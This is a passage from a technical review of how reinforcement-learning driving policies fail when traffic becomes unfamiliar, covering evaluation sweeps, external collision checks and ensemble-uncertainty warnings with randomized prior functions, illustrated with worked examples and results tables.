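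More fundamentally, the alarm would rely on the same network that produced the wrong Q-values. If the Q-value for keeping speed had fallen below the one for hard braking in time, the agent would have braked and needed no alarm. An alarm might still have worked if the Q-values had fallen together without changing the agent's choice, but nobody has shown that it would have. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a robot policy whose value function is used to predict failures, but its developers retrain it on the outcomes of real use. The truck would have to encounter stopped cars before its network could be retrained in this way.

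An alarm must also come early enough. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of a robot-control model, argues that evaluating a signal requires counting false alarms and misses and measuring the usable lead time, not just checking whether the signal separates failures from successes in hindsight. In the standstill scene, an alarm at 9 seconds, one second after the last chance to brake, would look correct in the records but would not prevent the crash.

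### A separate collision check

A vehicle can also get warnings from outside its policy. Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is easy to calculate and requires no training data. It is 4 seconds when the truck is travelling at 25 m/s and the stopped car is 100 m ahead. A rule that triggers hard braking at 4 seconds would stop the truck with 22 m to spare. The rule would not trigger when the truck starts braking gently 91 m behind a car travelling at 15 m/s, because time to collision never falls below 9 seconds in that case.

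The objection is therefore right about the standstill scene, where the vehicle could give a warning even though the policy gives none. Hoel and colleagues say that a real application would probably need an underlying safety layer, and Hoel assumes that such a layer always monitors the agent's decisions. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* mentions frameworks that leave collision avoidance entirely to an external "safety shield". The DQN agent drove without a safety layer, so its crashes are evidence about the policy, not about a complete vehicle.

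The speeding scene is harder for a simple check to handle. The car behind is not on a collision course while the truck stays in its lane, so the check would have to examine the planned lane change. It could then block the lane change if it detected a car closing at 30 m/s, but not if the car were just beyond sensor range.

A collision check also responds to danger, not to unfamiliarity. It works where its designers anticipated the danger and set suitable limits. Even then, it can hide the policy's weakness, because the truck stops in time and the collision count stays at zero. Engineers would see the problem only if they recorded how often the check intervened.

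### Failures short of a collision

Different measurements reveal different kinds of failure:

| What goes wrong | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Late braking | Gap and time to collision when braking starts, and the hardest deceleration |
| Near miss | Smallest time gap, and how hard other vehicles have to brake |
| Lost efficiency | Average speed, travel time, and trips not completed in time |
| Collision | Collisions per trip or kilometre, and speed at impact |

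Even a near-miss measure can fail to detect late braking. If the truck brakes hard with 100 m left, it never comes within 2.5 seconds of the stopped car, so the 2020 reward imposes no penalty. If it waits one second longer, it crashes. Only the gap at the start of braking shows how close the first case was to a crash.

Hoel and colleagues penalised near misses, but they reported test performance as the share of collision-free episodes and the total return. A near miss subtracts 10 points from the return, a loss the truck can offset by gaining an extra 0.1 points a second for 100 seconds. A faster policy with more near misses could therefore score as well as a careful one. Separate counts of short time gaps and of other drivers' emergency braking would distinguish the two policies.

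Lost efficiency matters because a policy can avoid collisions by hardly driving. In simulated intersections with blocked views, Hoel recorded collisions, crossing times and timeouts separately. One agent switched to a backup policy, which usually meant stopping, whenever its estimated uncertainty about the outcome exceeded a set limit. With the strictest limit, its collisions fell from 1.7% of episodes to none, but its average crossing time rose from 33 to 61 seconds.

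## Measuring how driving gets worse as traffic changes

The two crashes in the 2020 study do not give a failure rate or show the speed at which failures begin. To find both, researchers have to vary the traffic in a controlled way and measure the driving after each change.

### Four kinds of test

The simplest test is a single staged scene. A crash refutes the claim that the policy can handle stopped cars, but avoiding one is only weak evidence for that claim, because the policy might crash if the gap were 20 m shorter.

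A sweep repeats a scene while changing one condition in steps. Hoel and colleagues later ran a sweep with crossing traffic at 15 to 25 m/s. On the highway, an engineer could lower the speed of the car ahead from 15 m/s to 0. Suppose the truck always holds 25 m/s until it is 50 m behind the car, then brakes at 4 m/s². Over that gap it can cancel a closing speed of at most $\sqrt{2 \times 4 \times 50}$ = 20 m/s, so it avoids every car driving faster than 5 m/s and hits every slower one. The sweep would locate this 5 m/s limit, whereas the staged scene would show only the crash at 0 m/s.

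Other tests change one factor at a time and then several together, since a policy could pass both single-factor tests and fail the combined one. For example, a truck may start behind a slow car with the centre lane free. If the car ahead is stopped instead, the truck may still be able to overtake it. If the car is slow but other cars block the centre lane, the truck can follow it. If the car is stopped and the centre lane is blocked, the truck has to brake early and hard, and the DQN agent crashed in this case.

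Engineers can also keep whole types of scene out of training and test the policy on them, as the CARNOVEL benchmark does. These scenes can include changes that nobody thought to test separately. But the result is usually a single average, which depends on the mix of scenes and does not show which change caused a failure.

In any of these tests, a policy may score worse because the changed traffic is unfamiliar or because it is harder to drive in. Training a second policy in the changed traffic would help to distinguish these two causes. If the second policy drives well there, the first policy's lower score probably comes from gaps in its training.

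### What recorded driving leaves out

Developers often score a policy on recorded driving before they let it drive. In this open-loop test, they compare the policy's output at each recorded moment with what the human driver did. The output doesn't change what happens next, because the recording follows from the human's actions. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions affect what happens next.

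The stopped car shows how much this can matter. Suppose a recorded driver approaches it at 25 m/s and brakes at a steady 2 m/s² from 156 m away, stopping just behind it. If a policy brakes hard only within 50 m, its actions differ from the driver's for about the first 5 of the 12.5 seconds, until both are braking. In the recording, the vehicle has already slowed to 14 m/s at 50 m, and hard braking from there would stop it with 25 m to spare, so the policy looks a little late but safe. If the policy drives by itself, it reaches the same point at 25 m/s and hits the car at 15 m/s.

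*Combating the Effects of Speed and Delays in End-to-End Self-Driving* (Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild, 2023) gives further reasons why the two kinds of test disagree. Small steering errors in the same direction add up on the road but hardly change the average error on a recording. Delays don't affect the score in an open-loop test either, because each output is compared with the same recorded moment however long the network takes to compute it, whereas a moving car has travelled further by the time the output arrives.

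### Small cars at an unfamiliar speed

The same 2023 study compared both kinds of test using one-tenth-scale cars on a 17 m indoor track. A network steered from camera images while a person set the speed. Some networks learned from slow laps of about 24 seconds (0.7 m/s) and others from fast laps of about 15 seconds (1.1 m/s). One "teacher" network had driven all these laps, so a human's clumsier steering at high speed could not explain the results.

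Tampuu and colleagues then let each type of network drive ten laps at each speed and counted collisions with the walls. The steering error in the table is the average difference between the network's steering and the teacher's on recorded laps.

| Network input | Training laps | Steering error, familiar speed | Steering error, new speed | Collisions, familiar speed | Collisions, new speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
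| One image | Slow | 0.0232 | 0.0473 | 0 | 10 |
| One image | Fast | 0.0237 | 0.0266 | 2 | 16 |
| Three images | Slow | 0.0888 | 0.1298 | 0 | 20 |
| Three images | Fast | 0.0612 | 0.0614 | 8 | 19 |

The contrast is sharpest in the last row, where the error on recorded laps hardly changed but collisions more than doubled. The researchers attribute the small change in error to luck, because their networks tended to steer too little, which suited slow driving.

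Every network did worse at the new speed, even when that speed was slower and seemingly easier. A fast car has to start turning earlier to make up for inertia and delays, so the networks trained on fast laps turned too early when driving slowly and hit the inside wall. Those trained on slow laps turned too late at high speed and hit the outside wall. The collision counts come from one network of each type on one track, so another run could give quite different numbers, but performance got worse in all four cases.

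The input was familiar to the one-image networks, because a single image looks much the same at both speeds. Only the correct steering differs, which is a form of concept shift. A warning signal triggered by unfamiliar inputs would probably miss it.

Three consecutive images carry information about speed because they differ more when the car moves faster. Tampuu and colleagues checked whether this difference was visible in the network's internal activity. For each input, they recorded the activity of the last hidden layer and measured its distance $d$ to the five most similar patterns from training. A larger distance suggests a less familiar input.

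To judge such a detector, researchers often use the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen novel case than to a randomly chosen familiar one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(d_{\text{novel}} > d_{\text{familiar}})$$

with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best version of the detector reached an average of 0.83 for networks trained on fast laps and 0.91 for those trained on slow laps. Other versions ranged from about 0.72 to 0.93. A value of 0.83 means that in 17 of 100 such pairs the familiar input looks stranger than the novel one.

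An AUROC summarises performance across all alarm thresholds, so it does not show how many false alarms any one threshold would raise. The camera took 20 images a second, so a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar inputs would raise a false alarm every five seconds on average. The study did not test whether the distance rose before a collision. The unfamiliar speed was that of the car itself, and the track had no other traffic.

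### Several changes at once

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, object to rating a policy by a single score for unfamiliar conditions. They describe a scene by five factors: rural or urban surroundings, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. These factors give 96 possible combinations, though their simulator could not produce all of them. Each combination differs from 8 others in one factor and from 24 others in two.

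The simulator, VISTA, turns recordings of real drives into camera views that respond to the policy's steering. The policies learned from recorded driving, and many learned only from drives on rural roads on dry summer days. For each configuration, the researchers ran 100 episodes in the familiar environment and 100 in the changed one. An episode counted as a success if no collision, lane departure or other event ended it early.

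Moving from rural to urban roads and moving from day to night each lowered success by 31 percentage points on average. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by 10 points, and rain lowered it by 7. Moving from night to day reduced success by 67 points, so the loss depends on the starting condition as well as the new one.

The loss from two changes together did not equal the sum of their separate losses. Urban roads and night together lowered the success rate by 29 points, slightly less than either change alone. Averaging over different policies might produce such a result by accident, but the combined loss was also smaller than the sum for a single policy, which used image features from a large pretrained model called BLIP-2. This policy's success rate was 100% on familiar roads, 92.1% on rural roads at night and 60.6% on urban roads by day. On urban roads at night it scored 84.8%, whereas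 adding the separate losses would have predicted 52.7%. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting may make useful edges visible again at night. Other combinations did much more damage. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered the success rate by 81 points.

The first change also had the largest effect on a network trained directly on camera images, which fell from 100% to 63% after one change, 56% after two and 49% after three. Averages like these would not have predicted the urban night result. Researchers have to test a policy with a stopped car ahead and the next lane blocked to learn how it handles that combination.

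The policy with BLIP-2 features averaged 88.5% across the unfamiliar environments, compared with 57.2% for the network that worked directly from images. However, it took almost 2.4 seconds to make each decision, in which time a truck moving at 25 m/s travels 59 m.

None of the five factors sets the speed of another vehicle, so they can't describe either of the 2020 scenes. The episodes would also be too short, since they last 200 steps at 30 steps a second, or just under 7 seconds. A truck that started 200 m behind a stopped car and never braked would travel only 167 m in that time, so the episode would count as a success.

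### A city policy on the highway

The policy in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* also had to drive faster than in training, this time among other vehicles. It was trained on 35 hours of simulated driving on the streets and roundabouts of Parma, at an average of 6.4 m/s (23 km/h). The researchers tested it in closed loop on 40 familiar and 10 held-out scenes, with ten starting situations per scene. The held-out scenes included highway sections at up to 25 m/s (90 km/h).

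The policy collided in 3.75% of episodes in familiar scenes and 2.75% in held-out ones, and it left the road less often in the held-out scenes, so it did not get worse overall. A rate of 2.75% is not a whole number of collisions in 100 episodes, so it may be an average over several runs. With so few collisions, the difference in collision rates could easily be chance. Three collisions in 100 episodes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to above 8%.

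Another explanation the researchers offer is that highways require fewer difficult decisions than city streets. If so, the unfamiliar traffic was also easier, which may have hidden a drop in performance caused by unfamiliarity. The held-out set also combines highways with new city streets, and the study gives one collision rate for both. In videos, the policy had more trouble staying in the centre of its lane at highway speed, which the collision rate doesn't measure.

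A stopped car on the highway would have been a much harder test. The policy's view extends 96 m ahead, and it learned to brake at up to 3 m/s². From 25 m/s, it would need 25²/(2 × 3) = 104 m to stop, compared with 7 m from its average city speed. Even if it braked fully as soon as the car came into view, it would hit the car at 7 m/s, or at 14 m/s if it reacted one second later.

Unlike the truck's policy, this one may well have learned about stopped vehicles, because the simulator can produce queues at junctions and obstacles in the driving lane. But the study does not report whether any highway episodes contained a queue, so the low collision rate is not evidence that the policy can handle one at 90 km/h.

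Aggressive driving by others was the main cause of collisions in both sets of scenes. Some cars appeared right behind the vehicle at a much higher speed and did not brake hard enough. Others cut in with too little room. The researchers consider these collisions largely unavoidable. The rear-end collisions resemble the 2020 speeding scene, except that the truck in that scene caused the danger by pulling out.

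### More vehicles on the road

Traffic density is easy to vary in a simulator, and several studies do so. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy by reinforcement learning in one town of the CARLA simulator, with 20 other vehicles. It then tested the policy on ten new routes in the same town, with 0, 20 and 40 other vehicles.

| Other vehicles | Trips completed | Collisions per trip | Average speed |
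|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0 | 16.4 km/h |
| 20, as in training | 57% | 0.20 | 14.5 km/h |
| 40 | 33% | 0.30 | 10.7 km/h |

The percentages are averages over three training runs, so the drop from 57% to 33% is a drop from about 17 completed trips out of 30 to 10. Chance alone could produce this difference, but two other policies in the study also completed fewer trips in dense traffic, which makes a real decline more likely.

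The policy completed more trips on an empty road than on a crowded one, even though both differ equally from the training density. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar traffic from the effect of difficult traffic. Huang and colleagues would have needed a policy trained with 40 vehicles to separate the two.

The share of completed trips fell by 24 percentage points, while collisions rose by only 0.10 per trip, so many of the additional failures must have had another cause, such as the car getting stuck. In a different test, the same policy completed 7% of trips in an unfamiliar town with a highway. This is weak evidence about highways, because the policy completed 3% to 10% of trips in three other unfamiliar towns, and it averaged only 19 km/h in the town with the highway.

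In *DiDrive*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods trained on the same recorded data, also in CARLA, with 100 episodes at each traffic density. As the number of other vehicles rose from 20 to 40 and then 60, the success rate of one method, IQL, fell from 77% to 56% and then 33%. The researchers' own method, DiDrive, fell only from 92% to 88% and then 85%. Traffic alone does not explain IQL's 33%, because DiDrive learned from the same recordings and succeeded far more often with 60 vehicles.

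In that study, a car succeeds if it avoids crashing or leaving the road for 1,000 time steps, so it can succeed while driving badly. A method called TD3-BC succeeded in 87% of episodes with 20 vehicles, although it alternated between accelerating too hard and almost standing still. Its average reward was 956, compared with 4,903 for DiDrive.

The effect of density can also depend on other changes. In a second town with a different road layout, IQL succeeded in 58% of episodes with 60 vehicles, compared with 33% in the first town. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, deliberately disturbed the policies' inputs. With the smallest disturbance, none of the methods got much worse when the density changed, but with a larger one, three standard methods did worse in the denser of two test settings.

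*Evaluating the Robustness of DQN and QR-DQN in Traffic Simulation*, a bachelor's thesis by Toadere (2025), summarises an earlier study of a DQN, the type of policy the truck uses. That DQN was trained on a simulated highway with 40 vehicles, and it succeeded in 90% of episodes with 20 vehicles but only 61% with 80.

### One speeding driver or one stopped car

None of these studies reports separate results for one driver going much faster than the rest, or for stopped traffic on a fast road. Toadere's experiment comes closest in design. He trained policies on a simulated three-lane highway and changed one thing at a time, including the other drivers' behaviour. He concluded that a DQN variant that estimates the whole range of possible returns was more robust than standard DQN. But he replaced all the other drivers with aggressive ones, so the test does not isolate the effect of a single speeding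 car in otherwise normal traffic.

Tests with denser traffic can't replace tests with speeding drivers. If Hoel and colleagues had put 50 cars on their highway instead of 25, every driver's desired speed would still have been between 15 and 35 m/s.

Two sweeps in the 2020 simulator would measure the missing quantities. One would lower the speed of the car ahead from 15 m/s to 0, first with the centre lane free and then with it blocked. The other would raise the speed of the approaching car from 35 to 55 m/s and vary how far away that car is when the truck has to decide. Both should record late braking and near misses as well as collisions.

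The second sweep would also have to separate collisions caused by bad decisions from those caused by limited sensor range. Under the assumptions of the earlier lane-change example, the gap needed for a safe lane change reaches the 200 m sensor range when the approaching car is travelling at about 53 m/s. Pulling out too close in front of a slower car is therefore the policy's mistake, but even a perfect policy could cause a collision with a faster car, which may be too close while still out of sensor range.

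## Disagreement in an ensemble as a warning

The DQN agent that crashed in both highway scenes uses a single network, which gives no warning when traffic is unfamiliar. Hoel and colleagues also trained an ensemble of ten networks that learn the same task from different starting points and partly different data. The ten networks should give similar Q-values in familiar traffic, but they have no data to make them agree in unfamiliar traffic, so a wide spread in their Q-values can serve as a warning.

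### Lack of experience and chance

The ensemble's spread should reflect epistemic uncertainty, which more experience could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the situation itself, and more data would not remove it. Hoel gives a blocked view as an example of aleatoric uncertainty.

If the truck had met thousands of speeding drivers in training, its policy could have learned what happens when it pulls out in front of one. At a blind junction, a policy could learn from a million crossings how often a car comes out from behind the building, but it still couldn't tell whether one is there this time. The uncertainty about a dangerous cut-in that happened twice in training is mostly epistemic, even though the cut-in may look like bad luck. Two examples are too few to learn much about how such cut-ins usually end, and more would help.

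Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a coin to illustrate the difference between uncertainty about an estimate and randomness in the outcome. For a fair coin, the estimated chance of heads has a standard error of about 0.16 after 10 flips and about 0.016 after 1,000, but the next flip is still random. They warn that confusing the two kinds of uncertainty can lead to arbitrarily poor decisions.

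### How the ten networks learn and decide

Each member $k$ of the ensemble calculates its Q-values as the sum of two networks:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a)$$

Training adjusts the weights of the first network, $f_k$. The second network, $p_k$, is the randomized prior function, and its random initial weights never change. The factor $\beta$, which is 50 in the highway study, determines how much the prior contributes. Each ensemble member starts with its own random weights in both networks.

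At the start of each training episode, the program picks one ensemble member at random. That member drives until the episode ends, always taking the action with its own highest Q-value. This replaces the DQN agent's random actions. If a member overvalues a manoeuvre, it will try that manoeuvre when it drives, and the resulting experience will correct the estimate.

Each member also has its own memory of past experiences. After every time step, the new experience enters each memory with a probability of 50%, so the memories overlap but differ. If a cut-in happens only twice, each member has a 25% chance of storing neither case, so two or three of the ten will probably never train on it.

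The members then learn separately. Each draws 32 experiences from its memory and adjusts $f_k$ to reduce the loss

$$L_k = \mathbb{E}_M\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k^-(s',a') - Q_k(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

This is the DQN loss with the sum of the two networks in place of the single Q-value. Here $Q_k^-$ is the same sum with an older copy of $f_k$. Each member's target uses its own estimate for the next state, not the ensemble's average, so if the members disagree about a state, they will also disagree about the decisions that lead to it.

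After training, all ten members take part in every decision. The truck takes the action with the highest average Q-value among those whose uncertainty is below a threshold:

$$\arg\max_a \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} Q_k(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_v(s,a) < c_v^{\text{safe}}$$

The coefficient of variation $c_v$ is the standard deviation of the ten Q-values divided by their mean. If no action has a $c_v$ below the threshold, the truck takes a preset fallback action, staying in its lane and braking at 4 m/s².

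### Why fixed random networks keep the members apart

Suppose the correct Q-value for keeping speed in a familiar situation is 80. One member's prior contributes 10, so its trained network learns to output 70. Another member's prior contributes −5, so its trained network learns to output 85. Both members therefore estimate 80. When a stopped car appears, the priors might contribute 25 and −20 instead, and the trained networks have not learned to compensate. If they still output 70 and 85, the members' estimates are 95 and 65.

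Without priors, the members might agree even where they have no data. Osband and colleagues give the example of an ensemble that never receives a reward, whose members may all learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states they have never visited. Similarly, ten highway driving networks without priors could all learn that keeping speed is worth about 90 and predict the same value when approaching the stopped car.

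For a simple linear model, the effect of missing data can be calculated exactly. If the model has one weight $\theta$ that multiplies a feature $x$, the variance that remains after training on the data $D$ is

$$\text{Var}(\theta \mid D) = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i x_i^2 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\right)^{-1}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data and $\lambda$ the variance of the prior. Let both be 1. After 99 observations with $x = 1$, the variance has fallen from 1 to 0.01. But if $x$ was zero in all 99, it is still 1. A feature that marked cars as permanently stopped would have been zero throughout the truck's training, so the members would still disagree about its weight as much as at the start.

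Osband and colleagues prove that, for linear models with normally distributed noise, their training procedure produces members with exactly this spread. They describe such results as "sanity checks", not as proof that the method works in complex cases, and the truck's networks are not linear. Networks of this type also tend to continue a trend beyond their training data. A network that has learned to cancel its prior up to the edge of the data may keep cancelling it for a while past that edge, so the members' disagreement, and with it the warning, probably grows only gradually as traffic becomes less familiar.

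The experiments in the 2018 paper tested whether priors help an agent explore, not whether they give reliable alarms. In one puzzle, the agent earned a reward only if it made the right move at each of $N$ steps, which takes random exploration on the order of $2^N$ episodes. An ensemble with priors solved puzzles of up to 60 steps, and its learning time grew roughly with $N^3$, while ensembles without priors failed on the larger puzzles. This shows that the members kept disagreeing about places the agent had not visited. If they also disagree about a harmless place, an exploring agent loses little because it goes there and learns, but a truck that uses disagreement as an alarm might brake hard on a highway for no reason.

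### From disagreement to a threshold

The coefficient of variation for one action is

$$c_v = \frac{1}{\bar{Q}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}(Q_k - \bar{Q})^2}$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is the mean of the ten Q-values. Here are two actions with made-up values:

| Action | Ten Q-values | Mean | Standard deviation | $c_v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change left | 81, 82, 82, 83, 84, 84, 85, 86, 86, 87 | 84 | 1.90 | 0.023 |
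| Brake gently in lane | 79, 79, 79, 80, 80, 80, 80, 81, 81, 81 | 80 | 0.77 | 0.010 |

With a threshold of 0.02, the rule excludes the lane change and the truck brakes gently. Yet the lowest of the ten values for changing left equals the highest for braking, so none of the networks rates braking above the lane change. Their estimates differ only in how good the lane change is, and a vote among the networks would not have revealed that difference.

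In familiar traffic, the coefficient of variation of the agent's chosen action settled at around 0.01, with little fluctuation, after about four million training steps. Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at twice that level, 0.02. Returns in this simulator cannot exceed 100, so for Q-values close to that limit, 0.01 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1 point and 0.02 to 2 points. The truck earns 2 points in two seconds at top speed.

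A threshold chosen in this way should rarely interrupt ordinary driving, but we can't tell from familiar traffic how many dangerous situations it would catch. The researchers did not measure how often it interrupts ordinary driving, because they switched the rule off in the 100 ordinary test episodes and used it only in the unfamiliar scenes.

### The ensemble in the highway scenes

While the stopped car was still far away, the ensemble gave its highest average Q-value to keeping speed, and the truck would have crashed if it had kept choosing that action. When the car came into sensor range, the uncertainty rose above 0.02. Even the actions that kept the truck in its lane were too uncertain, and the uncertainty for changing lanes was orders of magnitude higher. The truck therefore took the fallback action and braked hard, early enough to avoid a collision. From 200 m away, hard braking leaves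 more than 100 m to spare.

The ensemble's preferred action was no better than the DQN agent's. The threshold and the fallback action, hard braking, prevented the crash. Hard braking happened to suit this situation, but it is not always safe on a highway.

In the speeding scene, the ensemble also gave its highest Q-values to changing lanes, but the uncertainty of those actions stayed above 0.025 until the speeding car had passed. The truck instead stayed in its lane and braked at 1 m/s², because that action had an uncertainty of about 0.015. After the car passed, the uncertainty of a lane change fell below the threshold and the truck overtook the slow vehicle. Here the warning applied to particular actions, and the truck could wait without braking hard.

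The uncertainty was above 0.2 in all the situations the researchers tested with an oncoming vehicle. The table compares these results and also shows them in points for a mean Q-value of 100.

| Situation and action | $c_v$ | Standard deviation at a mean Q-value of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar traffic, chosen action | About 0.01 | 1 |
| Speeding car, brake gently in lane | About 0.015 | 1.5 |
| Threshold | 0.02 | 2 |
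| Speeding car, change lane | Above 0.025 | Above 2.5 |
| Oncoming vehicle, various situations | Above 0.2 | Above 20 |

The ensemble's disagreement exceeds the threshold by a factor of ten for an oncoming vehicle, but by only about a quarter for the speeding car. The truck might have pulled out if the threshold had been 0.03, and it would have rejected even gentle braking at 0.014. The threshold worked in this scene because it lay between 0.015 and about 0.025, a narrow range that nothing in the familiar traffic revealed.

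The warning could also depend on which networks happen to be in the ensemble. Suppose the Q-values are normally distributed and a very large ensemble would have a coefficient of variation of 0.025 for the lane change. Ten members drawn at random from it would give a value below 0.02 about 30% of the time, and the truck would pull out. With 30 members, this would happen less than 10% of the time. Hoel and colleagues trained the ensemble from ten different random starts to compare its driving in familiar traffic, but they report each staged scene for only one trained agent and one arrangement of vehicles. The scenes therefore show that the warning can work, but not how often it would fail.

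A hard threshold also hides how close a decision was. The researchers suggest that a more advanced safety system could receive a continuous measure of confidence instead:

$$1 - \frac{c_v - c_v^{\min}}{c_v^{\text{safe}} - c_v^{\min}}$$

With $c_v^{\min}$ set to 0.01, braking gently in front of the slow vehicle would score 0.5, and changing lanes would score −0.5 or lower. Any score below zero counts as unsafe.

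No disagreement threshold helps if the danger is out of sensor range, as a car approaching at 55 m/s may be when the truck starts to pull out. The car does not change the ensemble's input, so it cannot increase the disagreement.

### Faster traffic at intersections

Two later studies tested the method at intersections and gradually increased the speed of the crossing traffic, which provides evidence that the staged highway scenes do not. Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, trained an ensemble to cross in front of or behind one to four other vehicles with desired speeds of 8 to 12 m/s. They then tested it with all other vehicles set to the same speed, which they varied from 10 to 20 m/s.

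The uncertainty of the chosen action in familiar traffic settled at around 0.04 this time and was at most 0.15 in 99% of cases. The researchers therefore set the threshold at 0.2, ten times the highway threshold. The uncertainty value that clearly indicated an oncoming vehicle in the highway study would have been borderline here. A threshold is therefore meaningful only for the task, rewards and training that produced it, and the researchers leave a more systematic way of setting it to future work.

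At the higher speeds, the uncertainty threshold prevented most of the collisions that the ensemble caused without it. The ensemble also took the fallback action in more episodes as the traffic became faster. The warning signal therefore grew stronger as traffic moved further from training, which is better evidence than a single scene. In one case, a car approached at 20 m/s, and both the ensemble and a standard DQN agent, using Q-values alone, tried to cross ahead of it and collided with it. With the threshold, every action became too uncertain as the ensemble's vehicle neared the last point where it could still stop, so it gave way.

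The method also helped in familiar traffic. The agent still collided occasionally in the 100 ordinary test episodes, and applying the threshold removed all of these collisions. Before one of them, the uncertainty rose sharply during the steps in which the agent should have braked. The researchers attribute this to the networks seldom training on rare situations, so they never learn to cancel their priors there. As with the cut-in met twice, the situation belongs to the training distribution, but the ensemble members still disagree about it.

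In 2021, Hoel and colleagues ran a harder test, in which a 12 m truck had to cross dense traffic at an intersection with blocked views. The crossing cars did not react to the truck, so that bad decisions would lead to more collisions. In training, the cars' desired speeds lay between 10 and 15 m/s. For the test, the researchers raised the upper limit step by step to 25 m/s. They started the truck close to the intersection, where it had a clear view, to exclude the effect of hidden cars.

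Without a threshold, collisions increased significantly as the cars became faster. With a strict threshold, collisions fell to almost zero, but more episodes timed out because the truck had not crossed within 100 seconds. In one example, where a car approached at 23 m/s, the truck crossed and collided without the threshold but waited with it.

A truck that keeps waiting avoids every collision, so the low collision rate does not prove that the ensemble identified the dangerous moments. Some of the waiting may have been necessary, but only a comparison with a policy trained at 25 m/s would show how much.

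### A weak alarm behind good driving

The 2021 study also varied the strength of the priors and the number of ensemble members. The table gives the results in familiar traffic without a threshold.

| Strength of the prior, $\beta$ | Members | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.0% | 29 s |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8% | 32 s |
| 300 | 10 | 1.5% | 38 s |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8% | 45 s |
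| 300 | 3 | 3.0% | 35 s |
| 300 | 30 | 1.9% | 35 s |

Hoel and colleagues consider these effects relatively small, although crossing took 50% longer with the strongest prior than with the weakest. A standard DQN agent collided in 4.0% of episodes, slightly more often than even the ensemble without priors.

In faster traffic, the settings mattered much more. If $\beta$ is too small, the members stay close together even in unfamiliar situations, and the threshold does not catch the dangerous ones. If it is too large, the trained networks have difficulty adapting to their priors. Too few members give an inaccurate estimate of the spread. A developer who tested only in familiar traffic could therefore approve an ensemble that drives well there but fails to detect dangerous situations elsewhere. The right value of $\beta$ also depends on the size of the rewards. It was 50 on the highway, 1 in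 the first intersection study and 300 in the second, so developers can't copy it from one task to another.

### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

An ordinary Q-value is an average, so the spread between ensemble members doesn't measure how much outcomes vary by chance in a given situation. Ten networks may all value crossing a blind junction at 8 points, although it sometimes ends in a crash. The 2021 study first addressed this with a single network that estimates the whole range of possible returns. Its output $Z_\tau(s,a)$ is the return at quantile $\tau$. For example, a tenth of the outcomes are worse than the return at $\tau = 0.1$.

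In a test with sparse traffic and a blocked view, this network's estimates correctly included a small chance of a crash. The truck still drove through at full speed because crossing quickly gave the best average return, so more training would not have helped. It collided in 10.8% of episodes. When the researchers instead trained the agent to maximise the average return over the worse half of outcomes, it slowed down before the junction. The collision rate fell to 0.1%, and the crossing time rose from 16 to 24 seconds.

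The Ensemble Quantile Network combines this approach with the ensemble. Each of its ten members estimates the whole range of returns and has its own fixed prior:

$$Z_{k,\tau}(s,a) = f_{k,\tau}(s,a) + \beta\, p_{k,\tau}(s,a)$$

The agent follows its own recommendation only if two variances are below their limits:

$$\text{Var}_\tau\big[\mathbb{E}_k[Z_{k,\tau}(s,a)]\big] < \sigma_a^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Var}_k\big[\mathbb{E}_\tau[Z_{k,\tau}(s,a)]\big] < \sigma_e^2$$

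To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, the method averages over the ensemble members and then measures how much the possible returns vary. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, it averages each member's possible returns and then measures how much the members differ.

In two made-up cases, a successful crossing earns 10 points and a collision loses 10. In the first, at a blind junction, all ten members predict a 90% chance of 10 points and a 10% chance of −10. Each member's average is 8, so the epistemic variance is 0, while the aleatoric variance is 0.9 × 2² + 0.1 × 18² = 36. In the second, a speeding car approaches, and five members predict a certain return of 10 while the other five predict a certain return of −10. The epistemic variance is 100, but the aleatoric variance is 0 because averaging over the members gives 0 at every quantile.

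In the speeding example, the mean of the ten Q-values is also 0, so the coefficient of variation would require dividing by zero. This may be why the 2021 study uses the variance instead, although the researchers do not give a reason. With rewards of 10 and −10, the mean can easily be close to zero, and then even a small disagreement produces a large coefficient. If the mean is negative, the coefficient is also negative and falls below any positive threshold, however much the members disagree. On the highway, steady driving earns rewards every second, so Q-values are normally far above zero and these problems seldom arise. The first intersection study could have run into them, because it used the coefficient with rewards of 1 and −1. The variance avoids these problems, but its thresholds depend on the size of the rewards. If a developer doubled every reward, the variance would be four times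 as large, while the coefficient of variation would stay the same.

The combined method was useful even in familiar traffic. The limits in the table apply to the standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_e$.

| Aleatoric limit | Epistemic limit | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9% | 32 s |
| 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47 s |
| 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71 s |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 49 s |

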